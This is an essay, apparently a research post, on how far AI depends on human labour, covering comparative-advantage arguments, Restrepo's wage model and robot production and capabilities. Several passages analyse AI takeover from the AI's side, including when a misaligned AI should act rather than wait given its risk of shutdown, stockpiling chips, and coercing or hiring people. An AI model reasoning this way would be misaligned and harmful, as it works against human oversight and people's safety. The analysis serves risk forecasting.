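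People have an advantage in durability. The microreactor study assumes that instruments last ten years, and a robot with dozens of moving joints might not last that long in heavy use. A human body repairs itself and can work for 40 years. The robot's savings in land and energy would have to make up for replacing it several times in that period.

### The comparative advantage reply

The comparison so far assumes that the AI has machines and computing to spare for plant work. The economics writer Noah Smith argues that it might not. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024), he accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but says that people could still have well-paid work. He bases this on comparative advantage, which belongs to whoever gives up the least other output to do a task.

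In Smith's example, a certain amount of computing could produce $1,000 of value by running an AI doctor for an hour, while a human doctor would produce $200. The same computing could produce $2,000 by running an AI electrical engineer. It is therefore better used for engineering, and the human sees the patient even though the AI would produce five times as much value as a doctor.

The same reasoning applies to a power plant. Suppose that in one day an AI can do 100 units of plant work or 1,000 units of research, and a person can do 1 unit of either. For each unit of plant work, the AI gives up 10 units of research, while the person gives up only 1. Say the plant needs 10 units of work a day.

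| Arrangement | Plant work | Research |
|---|---|---|
| AI works alone | 10 | 900 |
| AI, with the person doing research | 10 | 901 |
| AI, with the person doing plant work | 10 | 910 |

The person should do plant work, even though the AI is 100 times better at it, because the AI is 1,000 times better at research. Each unit of plant work the person takes over frees the AI to do 10 more units of research.

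Smith says the argument holds even if computing is cheap. However much AI there is, someone has to decide what to use it for, and a richer world would find ever more valuable uses. As the supply of AI grew, diverting it to a minor task would therefore mean giving up more valuable uses. This is a good reply if the objection is only that AI will be abundant. The principle would also hold if the AI in the example were a million times more capable.

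### When replacing the person pays

The table leaves out the land, energy and materials that support the person. Suppose these could instead run a machine that does 3 units of plant work a day. With the machine in the person's place, the AI would do only 7 units of plant work and 930 of research, up from 910 with the person. Whoever controls those resources would gain 20 units of research a day by replacing the person.

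Comparative advantage still holds as a way to divide work among existing workers, but it doesn't determine whether the resources that sustain a worker would produce more in another use. In the example, the AI keeps the person only if the best machine that could run on the same resources does less than 1 unit. The AI might also use the resources to expand itself. The person's contribution is worth 10 units of research, or 1 per cent of the AI's capacity, so the AI would gain by replacing the person if those resources could raise its capacity by more than 1 per cent.

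Smith illustrates this problem with horses, which took up city land and human care that owners could use more profitably once motor vehicles arrived. He says people and AI would compete for energy in the same way, and that AI could become so valuable that its owners bid the price of energy beyond what people could afford.

In an email exchange published as *Conversation with Noah Smith* (Newman, 2024), the blogger Steve Newman imagined a "planetary overlord" who cares only about material wealth. He asked why such a ruler would feed and house inefficient workers when the same resources could build more chip factories. Smith replied that comparative advantage needs a "producer-specific constraint", meaning a limit on AI that would remain even if AI were given the humans' resources. He said that whether such a limit would last depends on the technology. The two agreed that there should be plenty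 of work for people if some natural limit prevents the efficient conversion of resources into more AI, or if governments impose a limit, for example on electricity for data centres.

Smith suggested that the difficulty of making chips could be a natural limit. He cited Rock's law, by which the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, as evidence that energy alone can't be turned cheaply into computing. Newman answered that the world could still keep building factories, including older types if the newest became too expensive, and Smith agreed. A chip shortage may therefore protect people until new factories are built, which could take years. It could protect them permanently only if chip production depended on something that more land, energy and labour couldn't provide.

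There is less to disagree about today, because AI capacity is scarce. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second, which equals between 1,000 and 100,000 human brains by the estimates he cites. The figure is from 2023, and capacity has grown a good deal since, but replacing a few billion workers with computers would still take far more chips than exist, unless the AI does the work with much less computing than a brain uses.

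*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI* (Newman, 2024) raises further problems. A person may use valuable inputs less well than an AI, as when a human surgeon operates on a patient whom an AI would have been more likely to save. In a plant, the input might be a new turbine bearing that a technician fits badly. Explaining a job to a person can also take an AI longer than doing it. In the worked example, the person saves the AI 1 per cent of its time, or about 14 minutes a day. If the AI spent more than that on giving instructions and checking the results, it would lose time overall, even if the person cost nothing to keep.

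A commenter on Newman's post objected that people would do worse work, but using them would sacrifice much less, because an AI would have to be taken off something like fusion research. That is a fair answer when poor work is only less valuable, but not when it does damage. If a badly fitted bearing wrecks a turbine, the loss outweighs whatever was saved by using a human technician.

### Who owns the farm

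The person in the example can survive losing the job if they own property. Suppose they own the farm that feeds them, and the AI respects their ownership. The AI would pay up to 10 units of research a day for their labour, but up to 30 for the use of the farm, because a machine running on the farm's resources does 3 units of plant work. If the rent bought food from somewhere else, the person would be better off renting out the farm than working as a technician.

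The argument about human jobs therefore becomes an argument about property. Newman and Smith agreed that people could do without jobs if governments shared out wealth, for example by nationalising natural resources. Smith also expects governments to stop AI from taking all the energy if people's lives are at stake. But Newman points out that politics, rather than comparative advantage, would then be protecting people.

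A misaligned superintelligence that had taken over would be more like Newman's overlord than an employer in a market. It would control the land and power stations, and no government could limit its data centres. It would be in the same position as the English dictator in *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*. Smith says his argument assumes that people own the AI and that this might stop being true, so it was not meant to cover an AI takeover.

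### Restrepo's model: pay capped by computing

Some people compare humans after AGI to ants, and hope that an AGI would keep us around because even a weak partner can be worth trading with. In the podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin suggest that a paper by the Yale economist Restrepo could be read as a formal version of this idea. The paper's conclusion is comforting for some kinds of work, but not for running infrastructure.

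In his model, the amount of any kind of work that gets done is

human labour + computing ÷ α,

where α is the computing needed to do what a person does in one unit of time. If no computer can do the work, α is infinite. Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every kind of work, which is how he defines AGI, and that the supply of computing keeps growing without limit.

He then divides work into two groups. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy and maintaining infrastructure, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, can stay at a fixed level without holding back growth. The model's main result is that the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside machines. There may also be some supplementary work that only people do.

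Fortune (2026) reported the paper as arguing that most human work won't be automated, because it isn't important enough to be worth the computing. Restrepo says roughly this about supplementary work, but only as a possibility. Running power plants isn't supplementary work, because an economy can't keep growing if its electricity supply depends on a fixed number of people.

This is also why, according to Restrepo, the argument from comparative advantage breaks down. If AI specialised in some bottleneck tasks and people in the rest, the AI's output would keep growing while the people's stayed the same. The shortage of human work would soon hold back everything else, and it would become worthwhile to use AI for those tasks too. Restrepo adds that comparative advantage never required both sides to specialise. When one trading partner is much larger than the other, the larger one makes both goods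 and its costs set their relative price. Likewise, in the worked example, the plant needs 10 units of work and the person can do only 1, so the AI does the other 9. The person's unit is worth 10 units of research because the AI would have to give up that much research to do the work.

A wage can therefore never exceed the value of the computing that would replace the worker. In Restrepo's notation, a worker with a given skill earns at most

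A × CEU,

where A is the value of a unit of computing and CEU is the computing needed to do the most demanding work that the skill allows. Pay stays above zero because computing always has other uses, but it stops rising with the economy. In the worked example, the person adds 1 unit of plant work to the AI's 100 and so accounts for 1/101 of total capacity, or about 1 per cent. If the AI's capacity grew a hundredfold, the share would fall to 0.01 per cent. In the limit, labour's share of income goes to zero, and if half of all people stopped working, Restrepo writes, "we would not be missed."

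Restrepo is nevertheless optimistic about pay. He argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much in total as before AGI, because they could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to produce. If their total wages were lower than that, the economy would not be using them efficiently. The argument requires computing and human labour to be the only scarce resources. If land or energy is scarce too, Restrepo admits, the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for it. He thinks that workers would lose little even then, partly because AGI would also help to expand the supply of land and energy. Even if they lost more, he argues, the total income from labour, land and other scarce resources would still rise, and people own all of these. That might no longer be true after an AI takeover.

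Nothing in the model sets a minimum wage either. Restrepo's cap is a maximum, and a worker's upkeep could easily be higher.

### Objections to the model

*Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025), a response to Restrepo's paper, argues among other things that materials such as rare earth minerals could limit growth however much computing there is. To get Restrepo's results, AI would have to replace scarce materials, space and energy as well as labour. Such shortages would slow an AI's expansion, but they wouldn't obviously help people. If copper limits the AI, the copper in houses becomes more valuable to it, and a person who uses copper without helping to produce it becomes a bigger expense.

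They also doubt that workers would gain. Wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert part of a job, and the owners of AI might become powerful enough to pay workers less than they contribute. In the extreme case, an AI that controlled everything could take all 10 units of research that the person's labour is worth and return only the upkeep.

Thompson and colleagues also object that Restrepo takes the growth of computing for granted, even though yearly improvements in microprocessor performance fell from 52 per cent in 1994–2003 to 4 per cent in 2015–2018. They cite an estimate that people would remain cheaper for decades at many visual tasks computers can already do, even if the cost of automation halved every year. That estimate is for ordinary employers. An AI running thousands of plants would probably switch sooner, because it could develop an inspection system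 once and use it in all of them.

As one example of how much computing some tasks might need, they cited ARC-AGI-2, a test of working out unfamiliar rules, on which the best AI had scored 16 per cent and the average person 62. AI systems have since passed the human average, so the barrier did not last long for this kind of reasoning.

Physical work is a more serious difficulty. To address it, Restrepo assumes that computers can control whatever machines a job requires, and counts the energy those machines use as part of computing. Computer-controlled machines can already read gauges and adjust a reactor's power. Where no machine can do the job, α is infinite and the cap on pay disappears. A technician who can replace a failed transformer is then worth as much to the AI as the electricity it would lose without the repair.

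## Can machines do the physical work yet?

At the end of 2026, robots can do only a small part of the physical work that keeps AI running. People do the rest, so AI is not yet self-sufficient in Cotra's sense, meaning able to maintain itself and keep multiplying if every human died.

Just to stay switched on, self-sufficient AIs would have to run and repair power plants, the grid and their data centres. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz pure enough for chips, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits onto the wafers, and build more data centres, power plants and robots. They would have to transport materials between sites. Over the longer term, they would need substitutes for materials that ran short and protection from dangers such as solar storms.

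A superintelligence that knew how to do all this would still need machines in place to do it. Cotra expects those machines to come soon after AI is capable of the work, because AI companies and chip makers would race to automate. She doubts that regulation or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years.

### Would an AI that killed everyone doom itself?

AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that killed everyone under conditions like today's would probably destroy itself too. The group was responding to Yudkowsky's warning that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could look like everyone on Earth falling dead within the same second. People run the power plants and make the spare parts that the AI would need. Data-centre processors last about five to seven years, and a handful of companies scattered around the world make their replacements. Much of the knowledge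 involved exists only in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

The post answers four objections:

1. *The AI could work out how to do everything itself.* Perhaps, but without a test it would be staking its future on skills it had never used. Robots with good hands would not remove the risk, since most people have good hands and still can't do most skilled jobs.
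2. *It could test the skills first.* People would find it much easier to notice an AI making chips or maintaining its own grid than to notice one lying about its goals.
3. *It could enslave or persuade the people who have the skills.* It would need the cooperation of many people in many countries, which is harder to get than that of a small, chosen group.
4. *It might not care about surviving.* An AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize power in the first place. The post accepts that an AI might still kill people and itself, as some human murderers do.

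The second answer has become the least convincing. Cotra expects companies to ask AI to automate their factories because it saves money. If they do, an AI practising these skills will look like a good product.

A reader complained that the post never tries to solve the problem from the AI's side, and so misses obvious partial solutions. One is for the AI to delay building a chip factory, as long as it is confident it can build one before its chips run out. Suppose it needs a tenth of the world's AI chips and stores the rest. If a chip lasts six years in use and doesn't deteriorate in storage, the stock lasts 60 years.

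Power would run short sooner, although it would last longer once the data centres were the only customers left. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024. If each plant needed a repair every 90 days on average, the invented rate used earlier, the share of plants still running would fall to 1.5 per cent after about a year (90 × ln(1 ÷ 0.015) ≈ 378 days). The AI might gain more time by resting some plants and using their fuel later. But the lines between the surviving plants and the data centres would also have to keep working with nobody trimming the trees near them.

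The AI also wouldn't have to rebuild the whole modern economy. A 2016 study from NASA's Kennedy Space Center, described by Clark in *Import AI 480*, estimates that 12 to 41 tonnes of equipment from Earth could be enough to start a self-sustaining robot industry on the Moon. The first machines would be crude, like those of the 1700s, but each generation would build better ones. Within a few decades they would be making chips that were worse than Earth's but good enough for the job. This supports the idea that a small set of equipment could grow into an industry. However, the plan relies on Earth for cameras, motors and electronics until the robots can make their own, and on people to operate the robots remotely. An AI alone on Earth would have no such supplier, though it would have warehouses full of parts.

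So within a year or so the AI would need robots that can repair power plants, and perhaps decades later it would need a chip factory. Waiting is also risky for the AI, because people might shut it down or build a rival. Suppose it sees a 30 per cent chance of that happening if it waits, and a 50 per cent chance of failing to rebuild if it acts now. If the two outcomes are equally bad for it, it should wait. If better robots cut the risk of failing to rebuild to 20 per cent, it should act. The AI Impacts argument for people's safety therefore holds only while robots are poor, and it fails before AI is fully self-sufficient.

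### Cotra's ten years and Lee's fifty

In their 2026 debate in Asterisk, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, gave very different forecasts for self-sufficient AI. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, thinks it more likely than not within ten years, and says in her own post that it might come within five. Lee thinks there is less than a 10 per cent chance of it within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

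Lee's main reason is the record of earlier robots. He visited Starship, a company whose wheeled robots deliver lunches along pavements, and wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. Six years later the company was much larger, but the robots still hadn't spread everywhere, even though they needed no technical breakthrough. He thinks repairs and thin profits held them back. Even after someone builds a robot with all the abilities of a human body, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to make 100 million to a billion cheap, repairable copies.

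Cotra also thinks a superintelligence might bypass ordinary robots by directing laboratory work that leads to tiny self-replicating machines, partly biological. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes her prediction that a civilisation of superhuman AIs would probably develop molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Lee agrees that a clever enough AI would probably find some route, but thinks it could take decades. Robot statistics can't settle that disagreement, but they can help test whether ordinary robots could do the physical work. Cotra and Lee largely agree that the things to watch are how many robots there are, what they can do, what they cost and how often they break.

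### How many robots there are

About 16,000 humanoid robots were built in 2025, and production had been doubling every six months, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026). The market research firm IDC (2026) counted more than 18,000 shipped that year, over 85 per cent of them for performances, education, data collection and guided tours.

Shipment counts for 2026 disagree more. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives just over 22,000 for the first half of the year. IDC's figures, reported in TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026), imply about 24,000. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports a Chinese industry body's claim of over 40,000 from China alone. The two market research firms roughly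 agree, and the industry body has an interest in a large number. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports that Counterpoint's total had passed 38,000 by the end of September, with most of the growth coming from shops, theme parks and public places.

In the first half of the year, 13 per cent of the humanoids went to factories and 5 per cent to warehouses. Based on Counterpoint Research's total, that is about 4,000 robots together worldwide, roughly equal to the combined staff of six or seven US nuclear plants.

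Humanoid prices are falling fast. Unitree, one of the two largest makers, charged an average of about $85,000 for a humanoid in 2023 and $25,000 in 2025, according to its prospectus, as reported in eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public*. Research and education provided 73.6 per cent of its humanoid revenue. But the purchase price has historically been well under half the total cost of putting a robot to work, according to *Why humanoid robots won't catch up* (2026), an article in Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, that shares his scepticism.

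If robots became able to do most manual jobs, factories could make many more of them. Denain and Rivière imagine a surge in demand at the end of 2027 and think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. The tightest limit is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40, and today's output is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. More dexterous hands could triple the number each robot needs. These estimates exclude robots building robots and assume that ordinary engineers run the expansion, so a superintelligence might expand production faster.

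The number of robots at work also depends on how long each one lasts:

working fleet = robots built per year × average working life in years.

Producing 10 million robots a year would sustain a fleet of 30 million if each robot lasted three years, but only about 190,000 if each wore out in a week. Lee similarly argues that an AI could keep replacing robots that broke down weekly if it needed only a thousand of them, but not if it needed millions.

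### Hands

Lee thinks today's robots lack the human hand's touch sensors and fine control. Picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force, which is harder for a robot than dancing. The roboticist Rodney Brooks goes further and argues that engineers don't have sensors that could record what a skilled hand feels, so robots have little data to learn from. Others reply that robots could use different senses, as driverless cars use laser scanners because their cameras see less well than human eyes.

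The lack of data may be temporary. Meta has developed a thin knitted glove called Tactus that records fingertip force and hand position while a person works, even when an object hides the fingers from a camera. Clark notes that a rogue AI might pay people to wear such gloves. Hardware is a separate problem. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that today's robots would run into hard limits even with perfect software, partly because their hands are often weak.

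*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) provides the best evidence on what robots can do. It rates whichever robot did each task best, humanoid or not, as of February 2026.

| Task | Best results | State |
|---|---|---|
| Picking varied goods in a warehouse | over 99% reliable, close to human speed | in commercial use |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor | about 95% reliable, four times slower than a person | works in the lab |
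| Plugging in cables | 100% for four rigid connectors, 27 seconds each | severe limits |
| Inserting keys, laces and other small objects | often unreliable, typically 3–5 times slower | severe limits |
| Assembling flat-pack furniture | placed planks while a person turned the screws | early research |

The battery maker CATL claims that its humanoid robots insert connectors on flexible cables with 99 per cent reliability at human speed. But no one has tried using a robot to wire the inside of a desktop computer, where space is tight and the view is poor. A technician replacing a card in a plant's control cabinet faces much the same problem, and mistakes there have worse consequences.

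Robots don't need to be as dexterous as people if an AI can redesign the equipment they handle. Lee suggests giving machines bigger knobs. An AI could fit a new power station with large handles and parts that slide out in one piece. But thousands of stations already exist, and rebuilding them this way would take the kind of manual work that robots can't yet do.

### Brains or bodies?

Cotra thinks that software limits robots more than hardware does. She compares them with driverless cars, where the car was ready long before the software. If she is right, an AI that solved the software problem could immediately put every existing robot to better use.

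Remote control can test this, because if a robot succeeds at a task when a person steers it and fails on its own, its body was good enough for the task. Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at a party in 2024, apparently with people controlling them. The startup Physical Intelligence tried 15 simple household tasks, such as peeling an orange and turning a sock inside out. Its staff first guided a robot through each task by hand, and used 176 successful attempts to teach it the sock task. Understanding AI reports that on its own the robot could do ten of the tasks, but it succeeded only 52 per cent of the time and usually took four to ten times as long as a person. For tasks like these, Cotra seems to be right that the body could do the work with a person controlling it.

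Software has improved since. In August 2026 the startup Generalist claimed that its latest model could learn a new task from one human demonstration, and Skild AI soon claimed the same from one video, for tasks of up to ten minutes. Deployed robots are less flexible. In May a Galbot robot in a Chinese pharmacy warehouse took about 40 seconds to fetch each box and needed about five minutes of training for every new product, though the company says newer versions are twice as fast. After more than seven months, no one had announced a solution to a second list of household challenges, which included hammering a nail.

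Repairs also take longer than anything on these lists. Physical Intelligence's newest model remembers at most 15 minutes of its own actions, while overhauling a pump can take days. A general AI could keep track of the overall plan, but it would also have to react quickly. Clark describes a test of 50 games and web tasks that keep running while the AI thinks. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 36 per cent, whereas models with strong reasoning passed 70 to 80 per cent when the tasks paused for them to think. A superintelligence might have neither the short memory nor the slow reactions, and this part of the problem would then disappear very quickly.

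### Working hours between failures

A more intelligent controller might put less strain on a robot's motors, but it couldn't cool them once they overheated. In 2025, researchers at Stanford and Simon Fraser University found that their humanoid's motors tended to overheat after 5 to 10 minutes of continuous use. An analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis said in July 2026 that Unitree's popular G1 could now work for 5 to 15 minutes before resting for 10, which means it would work between a third and three-fifths of the time. Unitree builds its robots to be cheap, so other companies' robots may do better.

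Some faults appear only after long use. A few robots from Agility Robotics began to fall over whenever they crouched, but worked normally once they stood up again. Human engineers found that a circuit board in the leg had slowly bent over thousands of steps, until crouching pulled a cable loose. An AI might have found the fault sooner, but it would still have needed something to open the leg and fix it.

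Makers have begun to publicise longer tests. Le Fil Robotique's *Un robot humanoïde parcourt 1,2 million de pas lors d'un test d'endurance* (2026) reports that Figure's chief executive said in October 2026 that one of its robots had walked on a treadmill for nine days, taking 1.2 million steps, though it was attached to a power cable. In November, AgiBot put six humanoids to work in a Shanghai convenience store for 24 hours, and four finished. According to Neely's *Automation exception logs (robotics)* (2026), one of the others could not stock the shelves, and the other could not get round a full rubbish bin and walked out of the shop. The six robots handled 1,730 tasks, or between 12 and 18 per robot per hour, depending on when the two stopped.

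Two Xiaomi robots completed an eight-hour factory shift that month with no reported malfunctions, but the company wouldn't say how many parts they had sorted. Xiaomi says its robots' success rate per task rose from 90.2 per cent in March to 98 per cent by July (Maxam, 2026, *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory*). That is rapid progress, but at 98 per cent, a robot doing a job of 50 such tasks with no chance to correct a mistake would succeed only 36 per cent of the time (0.98^50).

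AgiBot now proposes to measure fleets by the work they do, in a unit called the Worken. It multiplies the number of active robots by their hours of unaided work and by their output relative to a person (O'Shei, 2026, *Measuring robot fleets by autonomous hours over shipments*). By this measure, 1,000 robots that work unaided for 20 hours a day at a quarter of human speed do as much as 625 people on eight-hour shifts. If they manage only four unaided hours, they do the work of 125. O'Shei warns that the time a robot is switched on often includes frequent human help, and that the comparison with people depends on how narrowly the task is defined.

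Few companies publish their machines' average working time between failures, the figure that would matter most to an AI planning to live without people. The published figures are closer to Lee's description than to a human body, which can work for decades.

### Power plants and power lines

Robots are already useful for inspecting infrastructure. Rivière and Denain find that robots inspect remote sites with high reliability, and inspection is one of the main uses for the 81,000 four-legged robots that companies built in 2025. The utility National Grid has sent one into a hall of high-voltage equipment in Massachusetts that people can't enter while the power is on. In a power plant, these robots could do part of an operator's rounds by reading gauges and finding hot bearings.

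Fixing faults is much harder for machines than finding them. In China, grid companies use robots to connect wires to live local power lines, but a crew has to drive the truck and lift the robot into place. Tao and Zhang report that a humanoid robot inspected a model power facility in a demonstration at a Beijing trade fair in August 2026.

The Fukushima Daiichi plant shows how slow robotic work can be, even when the owner has plenty of money and a strong reason to keep people away. TEPCO wants to remove about 880 tonnes of melted fuel and debris from three reactors. Its first attempt to take a sample with a remotely operated device, in August 2024, was called off before it began because workers had assembled the pipes that push the device in the wrong order, a mistake an AI would probably not have made. In September the cameras failed. In November the device brought out 0.7 grams. Radiation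 makes this an extreme case, but damaged plants are where an AI without people would most need its robots to work.

### Unwritten knowledge in chip factories

In a modern chip factory, vehicles on overhead rails carry the wafers from machine to machine, and software routes each wafer to the next one. People mostly install, adjust and repair the machines. An advanced lithography machine, which prints the circuits with light, has more than 100,000 parts, and its maker ASML stations engineers at its customers' factories to keep it running. Robot makers are starting with the easier work. AgiBot plans to move into chip packaging and testing, which come after the wafer is finished, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). AgiBot's first workstation on another production line took about four months to set up, and copies took one to two weeks.

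Lee imagines everyone in the chip industry vanishing and leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know things like which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies in Asterisk that companies would already have trained AI on this knowledge, since automating such work is profitable. If they hadn't, Cotra argues, the AI would be good enough at learning that it could start from the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

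The Taiwanese chip maker TSMC partly tested this by building a factory in Arizona. In 2023 it postponed the start of production from 2024 to 2025, blaming a shortage of workers who knew how to install the equipment, and brought in technicians from Taiwan. By late 2024 the share of usable chips there was reportedly about four percentage points higher than at similar plants in Taiwan. So the knowledge could move to a new place within a few years, which gives some support to Cotra's view. But the people who had the knowledge were alive to pass it on, unlike in Lee's example. An AI that recorded every repair and adjustment while engineers still worked at the factory would be in a much better position than one that started with the textbooks.

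Lee also doubts that replacing chip workers would be very profitable unless it made the factories faster. Cotra replied that the gain would come from building more factories, because demand for AI chips is growing faster than TSMC can expand.

### Container ports: fewer workers, no more output

Container ports are a good test of Lee's doubt because they suit machines unusually well. The boxes are standard, the ground is flat and the site is fenced. Driverless vehicles have carried containers in Rotterdam since 1993.

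The consultancy McKinsey reported in 2018 that automated ports had cut their operating costs by 15 to 35 per cent, largely through lower labour costs. But their productivity was 7 to 15 per cent lower, when people in the industry had expected it to rise by 10 to 35 per cent. McKinsey blamed a lack of skilled staff, poor data, departments that didn't coordinate, and trouble handling cases that didn't follow the usual procedure. In 2021 the OECD's International Transport Forum also found that automated ports were generally no more productive than others.

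A study for the dockworkers' union estimated that automation at two terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach had removed 572 full-time jobs a year in 2020 and 2021. A study for the employers found that paid hours at the same terminals had risen because the terminals handled more cargo. Both sides had an interest in the answer, but both findings can be true if the terminals would have hired even more people without automation.

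A port with 25 per cent lower costs and 10 per cent lower output still spends about 17 per cent less to move each container (0.75 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.83), not counting the equipment. An AI that wanted to be rid of people might accept slower ports. It could also fix the poor data and lack of coordination, so its ports would probably do better than the ones McKinsey described. Slow adoption is a bigger problem for Cotra's forecast. Almost thirty years after Rotterdam began automating, automated terminals had only about 4 per cent of the world's container capacity, by the International Transport Forum's count. Unions, high building costs and disappointing results all slowed adoption. Cotra expects AI companies to face less resistance in their own industry, but they don't own the ports or the mines.

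Lee expects automation in most work to follow the same pattern as in the ports. Specialised machines would do 95 to 99 per cent of a job, and employers would keep a person for the rest because that would be cheaper than using a humanoid robot. The remaining tasks are also spread across many places. If an AI needs copper from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine when the machine jams. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over these remaining tasks, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time from one broad training process.

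### How many people AI depends on now

Cotra guessed that today's AI needs tens of millions of people to sustain it, and Lee agreed, but neither had a count to base this on. Cotra would like someone to map the whole chain of production, recording what people and machines do at each step, and to track how the number of people needed falls.

The number of workers AI needs depends heavily on what one counts. Energy employs roughly 70 million people worldwide. If data centres use 1.5 per cent of electricity, their proportional share is about a million workers, and AI's share is smaller still. But a mine that sends 1 per cent of its copper to data centres can't run on 1 per cent of its miners. It needs at least one of each essential specialist, and so do the factory that makes its trucks and the refinery that makes their fuel. The smallest workforce that could sustain AI could therefore be much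 larger than AI's proportional share. It could also be much smaller than the number of people who now contribute, since most of them mainly serve other customers.

A better test is how much output would be lost if people stopped working. Cotra uses this test in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, to define three milestones for the production of AI, including its chips and power plants. Production reaches *adequacy* when removing all the people would no longer stop it completely. It reaches *parity* when removing the AIs would reduce output more than removing the people would. It reaches *supremacy* when output would rise if the people left, because their work would no longer justify the effort of managing them or the cost of feeding them. The physical production of AI has not yet reached adequacy.

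The count would also need to specify a time period, because if everyone left a data centre this afternoon, it would lose almost nothing by evening but nearly everything within a year or two. A useful study would give the loss after a day, a month and several years, and say how large an AI population the remaining people could support. It would distinguish engineers whose knowledge exists nowhere else from workers whom an AI could replace with anyone able to follow instructions. It would also count the farmers, doctors and builders who keep the essential workers alive.

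Cotra thinks it matters a great deal for AI takeover whether an AI would need a million people to help it, 100,000 or 1,000. If it needed only thousands or hundreds, it might find enough by threatening people or asking for volunteers.

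## Would an AI use human workers until robots could replace them?

An AI that wanted to keep its power plants and chip factories running would currently need people for most of the physical work. The world has about 3.5 billion workers and perhaps 60,000 humanoid robots. The workers already live near the plants and mines, while more robots would have to be built. Davidson and Hadshar point out in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that a company can run millions of copies of an AI as soon as it has trained one, but that producing millions of humanoid robots would take years, even with a perfect design.

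How long an AI would rely on human workers depends on how much work it could get from them and how quickly it could build robots.

### AI agents that already hire people

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise paid tasks that they can't do themselves. According to Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks*, it soon had more than 11,000 advertisements, including one for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour. An agent helping to run a convention noticed that beer was running low and paid a person to deliver some.

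Most of the site's customers are people, though. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 listings, all but one of them from RentAHuman. The sites labelled 676 of the advertisers as human, 72 as agents or bots and 31 as "other". Nobody can verify these labels, and the 72 listings came from only 20 account names. Just under half of the 779 listings required physical action. Some jobs that seem to come from an AI come from a person. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes a worker who earned $70 by standing in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job". The client was a Hungarian artist who wanted to try the site.

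The listings also show that supervising people from a distance is awkward. YeckehZaare found that 37 per cent required a photograph as proof of the work and 31 per cent required proof of the worker's identity. An AI that watched through a worker's camera could avoid most of these checks. Finding workers seems easier. RentAHuman advertises more than 787,000 profiles, although creating one doesn't commit anyone to taking a job.

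The startup Andon Labs has gone further and made AI agents managers. It gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but also made scheduling mistakes and placed large, unnecessary orders, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Fortune (2026) reports that the shop's two full-time workers are legally employees of Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. At a café run the same way, the lead agent screened applicants for a barista job, interviewed them by phone and made the offers.

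These experiments are small, and each has a human owner, but they show that today's agents can recruit and pay people. A superintelligence would therefore have little difficulty with that part.

### A tenfold gain from directing people

Davidson and Hadshar use "industrial explosion" to mean a period of very fast growth in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They expect three stages. In the first, which they call AI-directed human labour, people do physical work while following an AI's moment-to-moment instructions. In the second, robots replace the people and can build more robots without them. In the third, nanotechnology, extremely small machines do the building. Small things can copy themselves faster than large ones, and they give the example of fruit flies, whose numbers can double in days.

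AI-directed labour could start first because it requires better thinking but no better machines. Workers might carry phones whose cameras and microphones let an AI watch them and advise on each step. The AI could also use the recordings to improve a whole factory's methods, or to coordinate people at many sites and change the plan as they worked. Davidson and Hadshar, who call their paper a rough research note, estimate the gain in physical output by multiplying three factors:

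2 × 3 × 2 = 12, which they round to 10.

The first 2 is the gain from making each worker better. In the two studies cited, a worker three standard deviations above the average produced 1.6 or 1.9 times as much as the average worker. The AI would have to bring ordinary workers up to a level that only about one in 740 reaches. The 3 comes from differences between companies. Raising a firm's productivity by two standard deviations would multiply its output by between 1.7 and 3.7. The last 2 comes from office workers who lose their jobs to AI and take up manual work. *The industrial explosion*, a forum version of the paper, suggests that the tenfold gain could come within a few years.

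This is probably too high for physical output as a whole. The first two factors may overlap, since good management is one reason a firm's workers produce more. The third is right only if doubling the number of workers doubles output, but a chip factory with twice the staff still has the same number of lithography machines. A tenfold increase is more plausible for work that is short of labour and needs little equipment.

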